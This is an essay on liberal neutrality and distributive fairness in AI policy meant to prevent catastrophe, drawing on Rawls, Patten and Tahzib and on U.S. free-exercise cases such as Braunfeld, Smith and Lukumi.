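# Neutral reasons and uneven effects in AI policy aimed at survival

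## What it means for a policy to be neutral

In political philosophy, neutrality is the requirement that a state not take sides between its citizens' views of how to live. The philosopher Richard Arneson, a critic of neutrality, noted in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) that its defenders present it as a generalisation of religious tolerance. On this view, a state that stays out of religious disputes should also stay out of other disputes about the good life. Philosophers disagree about what staying out involves. A government may pass a law for a reason that favours nobody's way of life, and the law may still leave some people much worse off than others. Most liberal defenders of neutrality would call such a law neutral, but many of their critics would disagree.

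The disagreement matters for policies meant to stop artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a catastrophe. Suppose a few governments agree to ban the training of any AI system above a certain size, only because they fear that such a system could kill a very large number of people. That reason doesn't depend on favoring one religion over another, or ambitious lives over quiet ones. But the ban mainly burdens those who had no part in making it, such as a software firm in a country that was excluded from the talks, or patients there who were hoping for a drug that a larger system might have helped to find. They may well say that the ban is not neutral. Whether they are right depends on which kind of neutrality they mean, and their complaint may actually be about something other than neutrality.

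### The vocabulary of political liberalism

A conception of the good is a person's or a community's view of what makes a life worth living. It may be religious or secular, and a monk, a mountaineer and a mother who lives for her children may hold three different ones. Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who thought that free societies will always contain many such views. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. He used the term "comprehensive doctrines" for the broad religious, philosophical or moral outlooks, often in conflict, that reasonable people arrive at under free institutions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, he also concluded that only the oppressive use of state force could hold a whole society to one doctrine.

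Political liberalism is Rawls's answer to this situation. It holds that those who use state power must justify it with reasons that citizens with different conceptions of the good can share. Public reason is the stock of such reasons. The general idea is older and broader than Rawls's version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* traces it to Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, and describes it as requiring that the rules of common life be in some sense justifiable to everyone they claim to bind.

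Rawls demanded public reasons only on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, though some other philosophers want every law to be neutral. His demand applies to judges, officials and candidates for office, but not to civil society or the media. Scientists who sign an open letter about AI can therefore argue from whatever philosophy they like. A minister who defends a law on a fundamental question may voice deeper convictions too, but must in due course give citizens a public reason for the law.

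Rawls thought that secular reasons can also fail to be public. An argument that a law will produce the most total happiness over all future time rests on a comprehensive doctrine, just as an argument from scripture does. In debates about extinction, almost anyone can accept "this system may kill you and your neighbours" as a reason, but the claim that humanity must survive so that it can fill the galaxy with flourishing minds depends on one conception of the good among many.

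An overlapping consensus exists when citizens with different comprehensive doctrines endorse the same limited conception of justice, each for their own reasons. A Catholic may support religious liberty out of reverence for conscience, and an atheist out of distrust of priests. They share a conception of justice that includes a list of rights and some view of their priority. Agreement that human extinction would be terrible is therefore not yet an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense, though it may well draw on one.

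None of this makes political liberalism neutral in its foundations, and most of its defenders do not say that it is. *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection*, an article about discriminatory laws with neutral wording, separates legislative neutrality, which concerns laws, from philosophical neutrality, which concerns the justification for neutral laws. Liberals seldom defend both. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten imagines the United States staying neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship. Its motive is partial, but it is still neutral in the quarrel. For Patten, the motive behind state neutrality is a liberal value, each person's fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good, and the state does not owe neutrality to conceptions hostile to that opportunity in others. On this account, a sect that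 hoped for the end of humanity could hardly object that a law against causing it was not neutral.

### Four kinds of neutrality

Neutrality of aim, as Arneson defines it, requires that nothing the state does be intended to favour one disputed conception of the good, or one disputed way of life, over its rivals. *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection* reproduces this definition along with his definitions of neutrality of justification and neutrality of effect. Patten's wording is slightly wider. He says a state breaches neutrality of aim when it sets out to make a particular conception "more or less successful", so trying to hinder a way of life counts as well as trying to help one.

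Neutrality of justification concerns the reason for a policy. On Arneson's definition, the state must be able to justify its policies without relying on the "supposed superiority" of one conception of the good, or one way of life, to another. Patten similarly says that the state's "fundamental reason" must not involve a judgment about the value of a particular conception.

A policy's aim can differ from its justification, though the two usually go together and some writers, including Reis (2025) in *Liberalismo político*, treat them as one. In 2010 France forbade people to wear in public any outfit designed to hide the face. A minister could defend such a law without mentioning religion, for instance by saying that the police need to identify offenders. But legislators exempted outfits worn for health, work, sport, festivals and artistic events, and *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality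 Objection* infers from these exemptions that the government's real aim was to stop Muslim women from wearing the burqa. (The article's remedy is to test laws for general applicability, meaning whether the state also restricts other conduct that threatens the same interest equally.) Such inferences are always open to dispute, because officials have mixed motives and do not always reveal them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, this is why some philosophers prefer to judge the justifications that officials offer in public.

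For Arneson, neutrality of effect means that state policy should not leave any controversial way of life, or its adherents, at an advantage over others. Patten adds that one must compare the policy's effects with an appropriate baseline, meaning some situation from which to count gains and losses, and that the state can restore neutrality by adopting a second policy that offsets the first. A conception of the good can succeed, he says, by having many adherents (popularity) or by being easy for its adherents to live by (realizability). Most liberals do not require neutrality of effect, mainly because hardly any policy could satisfy it.

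Patten proposed neutrality of treatment because he was dissatisfied with tests of aim and justification. A government could pass those tests while establishing a church, provided it did so purely to strengthen its own authority and took no view on whether the church's teaching is true. Under Patten's alternative, a state is neutral if it accommodates rival conceptions of the good equally, judged by the help or hindrance it gives each one. A government that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25% departs from neutrality of treatment, even if the difference changes nobody's habits and no legislator thinks either life is better.

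In the converse case, a town opens a public field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Softball players fill it, but the town's few cricketers cannot form a team and so gain almost nothing. The town has treated the two sports equally, with very unequal effects. Patten holds that neutrality of treatment gives the state a reason that is often weighty but that other considerations can outweigh.

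### A Sunday closing law

In 1959 Pennsylvania made it a crime to sell clothing, furniture and certain other goods at retail on Sundays. Abraham Braunfeld and several other Philadelphia merchants, all Orthodox Jews, sued. Their faith required them to close from nightfall on Friday until nightfall on Saturday, and they had been making up part of the lost trade on Sundays. Without Sunday sales, they said, they would struggle to earn a living, and Braunfeld would have to give up his business. In *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected their claim that the law violated the free exercise of religion. The lower court had dismissed the suit before trial, so nobody tested the merchants' account of their losses.

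The statute satisfies neutrality of justification, at least on the state's account. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four justices, granted that Sunday laws began as religious commands, but said that by the twentieth century legislators used them to secure a common day of rest for families and friends to spend together. Wanting a shared day off does not depend on the truth of any religion, and legislators can choose Sunday because most people already took that day off.

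Neutrality of aim depends on what the legislators wanted. The law is neutral in this sense if they wanted people to rest, but not if they spoke of rest while wanting to fill the churches or push Jewish shopkeepers out of business, even though the text and the official reason would be the same. Warren recognised this possibility when he wrote that a law whose purpose is to impede religious observance is invalid even if it burdens that observance only indirectly.

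The law is not neutral in its effects. Compared with a week in which shops may open on any day, the statute made Orthodox observance more expensive, as Warren conceded, and so less realizable. The merchants added that it would hinder their faith in gaining new members, which is a claim about popularity. They asked for an exemption for people who rest on another day, which in Patten's terms would be an offsetting policy. But it is not obvious that the exemption would have made the effects even. It would let every shopkeeper trade six days a week, but it might give the Saturday observers an advantage in customers, since they would have Sunday to themselves. Warren quoted a speaker in the British House of Commons on the "absolutely free run" that such a shopkeeper would enjoy.

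Neutrality of treatment is harder to apply. The statute resembles Patten's playing field in that it treats everyone the same, closing them all on one day. But the field was open to any sport, while the legislature chose the day that already suited most Christians. According to Patten, one way for a state to treat conceptions of the good equally is to make comparable provision for each, as a town does when it builds a skating rink and a swimming pool as well as a skateboard park. By that standard Pennsylvania probably fell short, because it could have let Saturday observers open on Sunday. By Justice William Brennan's count in dissent, 21 of the 34 states with general Sunday laws did so. Warren thought an exemption might well be wiser, but that the Constitution did not require one.

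### Two complaints under one name

Braunfeld could make two complaints about the law, and people often confuse them. One is that the law makes a way of life harder to pursue, since being an Orthodox Jew now requires giving up more. This is a complaint about neutrality in the strict sense. The other is that the law burdens some people more than others, which is a complaint about distributive justice, the part of political philosophy that deals with how a society should share benefits and burdens.

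The complaints coincide for Braunfeld because his religion exposes him to the cost, but they don't always coincide. The Pennsylvania statute covered toys but exempted novelties and souvenirs, so a toyshop had to close on Sunday while a souvenir seller next door could open. The toyshop owner bears an uneven burden and may have good grounds for calling it unfair. But that burden doesn't depend on anyone's conception of the good, and the two shopkeepers may share a religion.

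A person can also be neutral and still act unfairly. Reis retells an example that the philosopher Joseph Raz discussed, in which a father stays out of a quarrel between his two children and the stronger child wins as a result. The father takes no side, but he may have wronged the weaker child.

The two questions are related because Patten bases neutrality on fairness. If a town taxes everyone to build a lacrosse stadium and builds nothing for anyone else, the residents who do not care for lacrosse lose money they could have spent on their own aims, and with it some of their fair opportunity to live as they see fit. For Patten, a state that disfavours a conception of the good without adequate reason does its adherents an injustice. But a burden can be uneven and unjust without any failure of neutrality, if no state has treated one conception of the good worse than another.

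Critics of AI policy use "not neutral" for two different complaints. The first concerns a way of life. Someone who has built her life around the hope of radically extending the human lifespan, for example, may object that a halt to AI research puts her ideal out of reach. The second concerns an uneven burden, as when a government objects that a treaty denies its firms the computer chips that its neighbours can buy. A reply to one complaint often doesn't answer the other. The government can accept that the treaty was not written for religious or philosophical reasons and still want to know why its firms should bear the burden.

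### Survival-first AI policy

Survival-first AI policy gives priority to preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Engineers train an AI model, which is a kind of program, by running huge amounts of text or other data through a computer that adjusts the program's many numerical settings until its outputs improve.

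Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers often use it as a stand-in for capability because more compute has tended to yield more capable models, and a developer can estimate it before the model is tested. It is a rough measure, since better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same compute.

People who want to put survival first have several instruments. Scientists and company executives sign public statements that warn of extinction. Campaigners call for a pause, in which developers would stop training more powerful models for a fixed period or until they could show that the next ones were safe. Legislators write thresholds into law, so that duties such as safety testing apply only to models trained with more than a given amount of compute or to companies above a given size. Developers offer a model they consider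 dangerous only to organisations they choose. Governments negotiate treaties and issue export rules that let some countries but not others buy advanced chips or build the largest models. Some writers go further and propose an authority that would monitor what people do with powerful computers, or that alone would be allowed to run the most capable systems.

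## Why most liberals reject neutrality of effect

Neutrality of effect has few defenders. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, names only four and complains that everyone else dismisses it with one quick argument. Tahzib is a perfectionist, someone who thinks the state may promote good ways of living, but he believes neutrality deserves more careful consideration. The usual dismissal conflates several arguments, some much better than others.

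### Four arguments against it

Rawls argued in Lecture V of *Political Liberalism* that neutrality of effect is impossible. Whatever a state does will influence which comprehensive doctrines last and which gain followers. He thought it futile to try to cancel these influences, or even to find out how deep they go. Liberals must accept "the facts of commonsense political sociology", as he put it in the passage that Tahzib quotes. For example, a country whose compulsory schools teach every child to read widely and ask questions will probably shrink the sects that depend on unquestioning obedience. Nobody can say by how much, and it is hard to imagine a subsidy that would undo the change.

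Joseph Raz agreed that complete neutrality is impossible, but added that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) quotes this phrase in support of its view that conflicting standards for AI can all be worth keeping. If Raz is right, the argument from impossibility does not show that pursuing neutrality is pointless, just as preventing burglaries is worthwhile even though no police force prevents them all. Peter Balint, a defender of neutrality cited in *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection*, similarly argues that ideals can guide us even if we never fully achieve them.

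Tahzib looks for a graded requirement of neutrality. He first considers a threshold, on which no policy may make it exceedingly difficult for anyone to live by a reasonable conception of the good. But a strict threshold would rule out almost every law, because somebody's eccentric ideal always suffers, and a lax one would allow large advantages. He therefore drops thresholds and says that a state is neutral to the extent that its reasons, aims and effects all avoid favouring one conception over another. But he has no general rule for combining the three, so his account doesn't help us judge how neutral a state is overall when its reasons are impeccable and its effects are very lopsided.

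So a state cannot have a duty to make its effects perfectly even, but Rawls's argument leaves open whether it has a reason to make them more even. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gave a deeper argument in 1989, which Patten summarises. Basic liberties have uneven effects because, when people are free to criticise and leave a community, dull and unpopular ways of life lose members they would have kept if the law had stopped people from leaving. Fair shares of wealth have uneven effects too, since someone whose ideal life requires a racing yacht will find that life harder to achieve with only his fair share. Liberals do not regret these effects. Even a government that could measure and reverse them should not do so, because they come from people using freedoms and resources they are entitled to.

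Kymlicka's argument only covers unevenness that arises in this way, so it doesn't justify a law that burdens a small sect for a trivial convenience. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume has therefore proposed a weaker version of neutrality of effect. In her version, an uneven effect creates a presumption that the state should accommodate the people it burdens. This presumption gives way if accommodating them would burden others too much. In *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*, a reply to critics of his book on minority rights, Patten says he once tried out this view and gave it up for two reasons.

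Patten's first reason concerns a racist who wants to receive public services in an all-white setting. On Réaume's view, his wish counts for something but is outweighed, whereas Patten thinks it should not count at all. His second reason comes from the *Hobby Lobby* case, in which the owners of an American company objected on religious grounds to a rule requiring employers' health insurance to cover contraception. Justice Samuel Alito suggested that the government could pay for the coverage instead. Each taxpayer would hardly notice the cost, so a presumption in favour of even effects might well support excusing the company. Patten objects that the owners would then escape their fair share of a common burden, and that asking people to carry a fair share does not deprive them of a fair opportunity to live by their beliefs. He admits that Réaume could adjust her presumption until it gave the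 same answers as his own view, but he thinks fairness alone would then determine those answers.

A third argument concerns compensation. A state that cannot avoid uneven effects can still restore neutrality of effect with an offsetting policy, so it seems to owe something to whoever loses by them. Patten cites Arneson and Kymlicka for the general point that liberals think no such compensation is due. Suppose a country repeals its ban on rival religions and the formerly protected sect loses half its members. To even out the effect, the treasury would have to pay for missionaries until the sect recovered, and the taxpayers would include the people who had heard its teaching and left. Patten's own example is a town that opens its field to every team sport. If fairness meant equal success, the town would have to subsidise cricket until it did as well as softball, or hold softball back.

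This argument depends on holding people responsible for their ideals. Patten says that adults who have their liberties and a fair share of resources cannot complain merely because they have adopted an expensive or unpopular ideal. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, another of his critics, replies that it is bad luck to be born into a small or struggling culture. Patten concedes that nobody controls how many other people share their preferences, but he thinks people in a liberal society may have some indirect control over their own preferences. That seems a fair answer to someone who takes up an expensive sport, but a weaker one to someone raised in a faith. It fails where the burden has nothing to do with anyone's ideals. An engineer who cannot buy advanced chips because of where she lives has made no choice that others could hold her responsible for.

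The last of the four arguments is that nobody knows which baseline to use. Tahzib considers the options for the United Kingdom, taking the population to be 60% Christian, 25% atheist, 5% Muslim and 2% Hindu. If the baseline is equal numbers, the government should apparently recruit Hindus and discourage Christians until the groups match. If the baseline is the present proportions, the government must preserve them, even though past governments may have produced them by favouring one church. A baseline of fair opportunity gives more sensible results, but then we could ask whether people have a fair opportunity without talking about neutral effects at all. Tahzib thinks equal resources might still work as a baseline.

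The baseline problem is real, but it isn't unique to neutrality of effect. Anyone who claims that a policy has made them worse off is comparing it with some alternative. A ban on training very large AI systems deprives a patient of a new drug if we compare it with a future in which safe research produces the drug, but she loses nothing if we compare it with a future in which one of those systems kills her. So people who count gains and losses should state and defend their baseline rather than stop counting.

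### Why a neutral reason may be too little

Patten thinks it would be a mistake to fall back on the reason for a policy if effects are too demanding a test. To explain why, he describes a state that, with intentions *I*, adopts policy *P*, which we can expect to have effects *E*. Tests of aim and justification depend only on *I*, while neutrality of effect depends only on *E*.

In the earlier example, a government establishes a church for the sake of social order, without judging its teaching, so the legislators' aim and justification are both neutral. Yet Patten points out that an established church is about the clearest case of non-neutrality there is, and a test that allows it permits too much. Neutrality of effect rules it out, but only because it rules out almost everything, including the basic liberties. Defenders of neutrality therefore seem to have to choose between a standard that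 allows an established church and one that hardly any policy can meet.

Tahzib argues that legislators who favour the church only as a tool still prefer it in one perfectly good sense. Suppose a man called Alf is locked in a room with a banana and a pear, and takes the banana because he badly needs potassium. He has preferred the banana, whatever his reason. Members of the other churches would surely say the same of the legislators. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests a different defence, that the state is neutral so long as it would have established some other church if that one had been better for stability. Patten compares this state to a football referee who helps the losing side to make the match more exciting. Few players on the winning side would call him neutral, even though he would have done the same for them if they had been losing.

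Real policies also raise this problem. Many Western states choose an official language, set a core curriculum, adopt national holidays and rename streets after national heroes, often for the neutral purpose of keeping the peace among their citizens. These policies still promote one common culture, and Tahzib, following Kymlicka, notes that governments have met serious resistance from some of the people they tried to integrate into it.

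Patten's alternative, neutrality of treatment, concerns *P*. It differs from neutrality of effect only if we can measure what the state puts in without measuring what comes out. Patten imagines a philanthropist supporting two worthy projects. She can give each the same amount of money, or she can give each whatever it needs to be as successful as the other. These are different rules, and neutrality of treatment resembles the first. By that standard, the town with the sports field has not taken sides against its cricketers.

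According to Patten, a state can treat conceptions of the good equally in several ways. It can make general rules and leave the rest to individuals and the market, provide separate but comparable facilities for different groups, or provide things that are useful on almost any conception of the good. His examples of the last include the police and the fire service. A city that protects a synagogue from fire is helping a religion, but it protects every other building too, and presumably everyone values the service.

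The political theorist Chiara Cordelli argues that neutrality of treatment also fails in some cases. In the case she calls Divine Egalitarianism, a state treats every conception of the good equally but justifies its laws on theological grounds. These laws intuitively seem to her not to be neutral, and neutrality of treatment cannot explain why because it ignores the reasons for a law. Patten replies that defenders of neutrality of justification usually ask how a charitable observer would justify a law, and such an observer would defend an egalitarian law by appealing to equality. He finds the religious motive "a little troubling" but sees no need to abandon the law because of it. He adds that if we want to condemn the motive, we can do so with a further principle.

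His reply shows that "the justification of a law" can mean two things. Tahzib distinguishes the reasons officials give in public from the good neutral reasons that exist, whether or not anyone has given them. Divine Egalitarianism fails a neutrality test that looks at the reasons officials give, but passes one that looks at the reasons that exist. Patten is probably right that the law itself can stand. But if an unbeliever hears ministers say that God requires her to obey it, she has a complaint about how they address her that she would not have if they had appealed to equality.

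Patten concedes more on another of Cordelli's cases, which concerns symbols. Crucifixes hang in Italian courtrooms, and a taxpayer-funded chaplain opens each session of the U.S. Senate with a prayer. Neither seems to reduce anyone's opportunities, so a theory based on fair opportunity has trouble objecting to them. Patten had thought of such symbols as a kind of tax on those they leave out. He now says that neutrality of treatment needs further support from values such as fair access to the state's symbolic resources. Tahzib worries that this goes too far. If a state-funded Christmas tree reduces a non-Christian's opportunities, then an advertisement for National Health Service jobs must reduce the opportunities of everyone who wants some other career.

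Anyone judging a policy has to look at both the reasons for it and how it treats people. A test of reasons alone would allow a government to establish a church for the sake of order, and a test of treatment alone would allow an egalitarian law that officials defend from scripture.

### How burdens can weaken a reason

The philosopher Michael Pendlebury has argued that effects also matter to justification itself. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, reports the argument and illustrates it with the nation-building policies that Kymlicka defends. A state needs its citizens to feel some solidarity to support egalitarian policies, and the practical way to create it is to build a shared national culture, which will inevitably lean towards the majority's. The reason for building this culture doesn't depend on the majority's way of life being better. But the policy puts minorities at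 a disadvantage, so they can reasonably find the reason less compelling. Lowry adds that other reasonable citizens should find it less compelling too. He proposes keeping the policy and adding rights for minorities, which make it easier for them to accept.

For Lowry, neutrality of justification has a negative and a positive part. The negative part rules out justifications that depend on controversial claims about the good. The positive part requires reasons whose force all reasonable members of society can appreciate. Nation-building without minority rights meets the negative requirement but not the positive one. Arneson's definition contains only the negative part, so under it the same policy is neutral and the minorities' complaint is about fairness. The state has to answer their complaint under either definition.

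Pendlebury's point does not bring back neutrality of effect, as Lowry makes clear. A burden weakens the reason for a policy only if people can reasonably give that burden weight, so a racist's dislike of mixed services does not count. Even when a burden does weaken the reason, a very good reason may still outweigh it, and the people burdened may have to accept that.

A national culture mainly benefits the people who already share it, whereas a policy that really prevented human extinction would save the people it burdens along with everyone else. Those people cannot easily say that the reason for the policy has no force for them, but they can question why the burden should fall on them in particular. A software firm outside a treaty may accept the need for a limit and still see no good reason why its competitors inside the treaty should be allowed to build systems that it is forbidden to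 build. The burden hardly weakens the case for having a limit, but it can seriously weaken the case for setting the limit in a particular place, especially if another place would have been just as safe.

Pendlebury's argument also applies to any social group, whether or not its members share a conception of the good. It is therefore relevant to uneven burdens between countries, firms and age groups, which the usual definitions of neutrality don't cover.

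### What the state still owes

Liberals who reject neutrality of effect can still offer something to those who lose out. Patten starts from what he calls the standard package of liberal rights, which includes Rawls's basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls's principles of justice also require a fair distribution of income and wealth. Liberals disagree about whether this is enough. Patten reads Rawls, Brian Barry and Samuel Scheffler as suggesting that once people have the package, whatever happens to their cultures is just. Patten thinks the state must normally also treat people's commitments neutrally.

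Rawls did accept a further constraint on public spending. The benefit criterion is the traditional principle that people should pay tax in proportion to the benefits they receive. Rawls thought it a poor guide to taxation in general, which the principles of justice should settle. But he thought it was right for optional goods that the market doesn't supply and that some citizens want the government to provide once those principles are satisfied. He imagined an "exchange branch" of government in which citizens could arrange to provide such goods and share the cost according to how much each benefited. He said that making people pay for benefits that only others want is no better justified than making them refund other people's private spending. He applied the same reasoning to the arts and sciences, which the state may support from general taxation if this promotes the social conditions of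 justice, but not merely because some citizens value them.

The criterion explains what is wrong with a lacrosse stadium that everyone pays for and few people want, but not what is wrong with a special tax on lacrosse that pays for schools, because schools are not optional. Patten thinks this tax is still unfair because it makes people who enjoy an activity with no essential connection to justice pay for something everybody needs. So the state has to be fair about who pays even when a good is essential.

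Protection from catastrophe is, on the whole, not optional in Rawls's sense, because just institutions cannot survive the death of everyone in them, and people must be alive to pursue nearly any conception of the good. Such protection looks much more like the fire service than like a lacrosse stadium. A householder who is sure that his house will never burn down still pays for the fire service. For the same reason, a citizen who thinks the danger from AI is negligible has no automatic right to opt out of the burden of guarding against it.

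But a city that needs a fire service may not need a fire station on every street. Past some point, more protection means giving up things that people value differently, such as wealth, speed or the hope of a cure, and it becomes harder to argue that everyone needs the extra safety. The purpose of a precaution matters too. Some precautions may be worth taking only on the view that we should count the vast number of people who might live in the distant future if humanity survives. Taxing everyone for those precautions looks more like taxing everyone for the stadium, unless supporters can justify them without relying on that view.

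Comparing the policy with the lacrosse tax helps in deciding who should bear the burden. Lacrosse has nothing to do with schools, but if the fears about very large AI systems are correct, training them creates the danger. Putting the burden on those who train them is therefore more like charging the owners of fireworks factories for fire inspections than like taxing a sport. The comparison counts against the policy if it also burdens people whose work poses no such danger, or spares others whose work is just as dangerous.

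### Is AI policy a basic matter?

Rawls required public reasons only on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so his requirement may not reach much of AI policy. A rule requiring large developers to report on their safety tests looks like ordinary regulation. But a law that let officials monitor what people do on their own computers would affect basic liberties, and a law that gave one authority sole control of the most powerful AI systems would affect the structure of government. One might also argue that protecting citizens from being killed is a matter of basic justice whatever the means. That would extend the requirement to all survival-first policy, but also to building codes and speed limits, which is probably more than Rawls intended.

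Lowry thinks the limit is a mistake. In his view, neutrality matters because people do not choose to be subject to political authority, and that is as true of a minor regulation as of a constitution. He accepts that justification matters more for stability when the issue is basic. If he is right, it makes sense to expect public reasons for every survival-first policy and to worry more about their absence when the policy affects liberties or the structure of government.

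Patten similarly argues that whether neutrality should give way depends on how much the policy reduces people's fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good, how important the state's other goal is, and whether the state could reach that goal while staying neutral. Neutrality counts for more when a policy touches commitments such as religion, family or sexuality. Preventing a catastrophe is about as important a goal as a state can have, so it could override neutrality if the state had no neutral way to achieve it. The third consideration is therefore especially important for AI policy, because people who are frightened enough may not look hard for a less burdensome way to be safe.

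### Five questions to ask of a policy

These arguments suggest five questions to ask of any survival-first AI policy.

1. What reason do its supporters give? If the stated reason depends on a conception of the good, there may still be a good neutral reason that nobody has mentioned. That could save the policy, though people may still object to the way its supporters defended it.

2. What value judgments enter when people weigh that reason against the costs? Almost everyone wants to stay alive, but they may disagree about how much to give up for a small reduction in risk. Lowry suggests a helpful test, which is to remove whatever support the justification gets from controversial claims about the good and ask whether the rest would be adequate on its own.

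3. Whom does the rule cover, and whom does it exempt? Neutrality of treatment depends on what the state does to each group, so it matters whether equally dangerous activities face the same rule.

4. Who gains and who loses, and compared with what? An uneven result doesn't by itself show that anyone has acted wrongly, but a large burden on one group calls for an explanation, and the answer may change with the baseline.

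5. Who decides? When Patten asks how a state should treat its citizens' commitments, he assumes that they already have a democratic process and equal rights within it. People whom a foreign government or a private company shuts out of a decision do not have that, even if the decision turns out to be a good one.

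## Courts and neutral laws, from peyote to pandemic closures

American courts have long dealt with laws that have a neutral reason but burden some people more than others. The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids laws "prohibiting the free exercise" of religion, and almost any law will interfere with somebody's religion, so judges have had to decide when that interference is unconstitutional. Their answers protect only religion, and philosophers may disagree with them. But judges have to apply their principles to actual statutes with lists of exemptions, and many disputes about AI policy concern similar lists.

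### Peyote in Oregon

Alfred Smith and Galen Black worked for a private drug rehabilitation organisation in Oregon. It fired them for taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, at a ceremony of the Native American Church, to which they both belonged. The state then refused them unemployment benefits on the ground that they had lost their jobs through misconduct. Possessing peyote was a felony in Oregon. The drug law made an exception for substances prescribed by a medical practitioner, but not for sacraments.

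In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Oregon. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, held that believers must obey a neutral law of general applicability even if it forbids something their religion requires. Oregon had banned peyote for everyone, and the burden on the Native American Church was a side effect of a drug law. A state could not, however, ban casting statues only when people meant to worship them.

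Smith and Black had asked the Court to apply a stricter test from earlier cases, which required the government to have a compelling interest before substantially burdening a religious practice. Scalia thought this test would let each believer become "a law unto himself", and that people would soon claim exemptions from taxes, vaccination and traffic laws. He did not think judges could contain the problem by protecting only the most important practices, because they would then have to rule that getting married in church matters more to a faith than throwing rice at the wedding. He added that the Court already treated race similarly. The state does not need a compelling reason to use a race-neutral police entrance examination, even if one racial group does worse on it.

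This is close to the political liberal's rejection of neutrality of effect. Scalia acknowledged that leaving exemptions to legislators would put uncommon religious practices at a "relative disadvantage". Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico had exempted sacramental peyote, but Oregon had not. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in dissent that the federal government had exempted sacramental wine during Prohibition. Catholics had far more votes than the Native American Church, which presumably helped them get that exemption. So even if legislators sincerely have neutral reasons for every law, larger groups may still be more likely to get exemptions.

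Blackmun also objected to the way the majority described the state's interest. He argued that the Court should have weighed Oregon's narrow interest in refusing one exception for ceremonial peyote, not its broad interest in fighting drugs, which nobody had asked it to abandon. His argument applies to any policy with a very important purpose, because exempting a small group may barely harm that purpose. Scalia, however, was concerned about all the other groups that would then ask for exemptions.

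Congress sided with Blackmun by passing the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which restricts substantial burdens on religion even when they come from a generally applicable rule, according to Teaching American History's *Employment Division, Department of Human Resources of Oregon v. Smith*. The Supreme Court later held that Congress could not impose the act on the states, so Scalia's rule still governs challenges to state laws under the federal Constitution.

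### Animal sacrifice in Hialeah

In April 1987 a Santeria church leased land in Hialeah, Florida, and announced plans to build a house of worship. Santeria began in Cuba as a fusion of Yoruba religion and Catholicism. Its followers sacrifice chickens, goats and other animals to spirits called orishas, and usually cook and eat them afterwards. The city council called an emergency meeting in June, and by late September it had passed four ordinances, with penalties of up to $500 and 60 days in jail. The council said it wanted to protect public health and prevent cruelty to animals. Neither reason depends on a conception of the good that Santeria's followers would have to reject.

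The exemptions were harder to explain. Three of the ordinances outlawed almost nothing except Santeria sacrifice. The council defined a sacrifice as an unnecessary killing in a ritual "not for the primary purpose of food consumption", which left kosher slaughter legal. Residents could still fish, hunt, exterminate mice and have stray animals put down. A hunter could take his kill home and eat it without inspection, and the council did nothing about restaurant garbage, although witnesses testified that it caused the same health hazards. The fourth ordinance, which confined slaughter to zoned slaughterhouses, exempted businesses that killed small numbers of pigs or cattle. The city's lawyer conceded that a Santeria sacrifice would be illegal even inside a licensed and inspected slaughterhouse.

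All nine justices voted against the city in *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Court, found that the council's object was to suppress Santeria. Council members had made hostile remarks at the June meeting, and the police department's chaplain had called the religion an abomination. But only one other justice joined the part of Kennedy's opinion that relied on these remarks. The majority inferred the object from the ordinances' wording and what they covered. Kennedy wrote that a law's effect in practice is "strong evidence of its object", but that an adverse effect does not always show that lawmakers meant to target anyone.

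In *Lukumi*, the Court treated a law's effects as evidence of its aims. It did not hold that a burden on one religion is wrong in itself, and *Smith* remained the law.

Kennedy also held that the ordinances were not generally applicable, because the city pursued health and animal welfare only against people who killed for religious reasons. He did not define general applicability precisely, since these ordinances fell far below any plausible standard. A law that fails the test can still survive if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Kennedy found that the exemptions weakened the city's case here too, because a government that tolerates the same harm from hunters and restaurants will struggle to show that preventing it is a compelling interest.

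### A test for hidden aims

In *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection*, the philosopher Étienne Brown discusses laws like Hialeah's. The objection, as he states it, is that many laws with a neutral justification are intended to impose costs, or confer unearned privileges, on people who hold a particular conception of the good. A liberal who asks only about the justification will miss such laws. Brown thinks Patten's established church is not the best example, because the imaginary legislators are hiding nothing.

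Brown's main example is France's 2010 ban on hiding the face in public. The law does not mention religion, and Brown suspects that legislators left it out deliberately. If the ban is meant to help the police identify offenders, it should also cover carnival masks, which hide a face as well as burqas do, but it exempts them.

In 2013, Quebec's government proposed a subtler law that would have stopped civil servants from wearing conspicuous religious signs, such as headscarves and turbans, but not small crosses or rings engraved with a Star of David. The minister responsible said the ban would strengthen public confidence in a neutral civil service. The proposal had no formal list of exemptions, but the word "conspicuous" had the same effect, since Christianity does not require its followers to wear anything large. Brown finds it implausible that an employee with a small visible sign is more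 impartial than one with a headscarf.

Brown borrows the test of general applicability from the American cases to detect such aims, but he defines it more broadly than the judges do. They compare religious conduct with secular conduct, while he compares all actions that threaten the same interest equally, so a rule could fail his test by favouring one trade over another.

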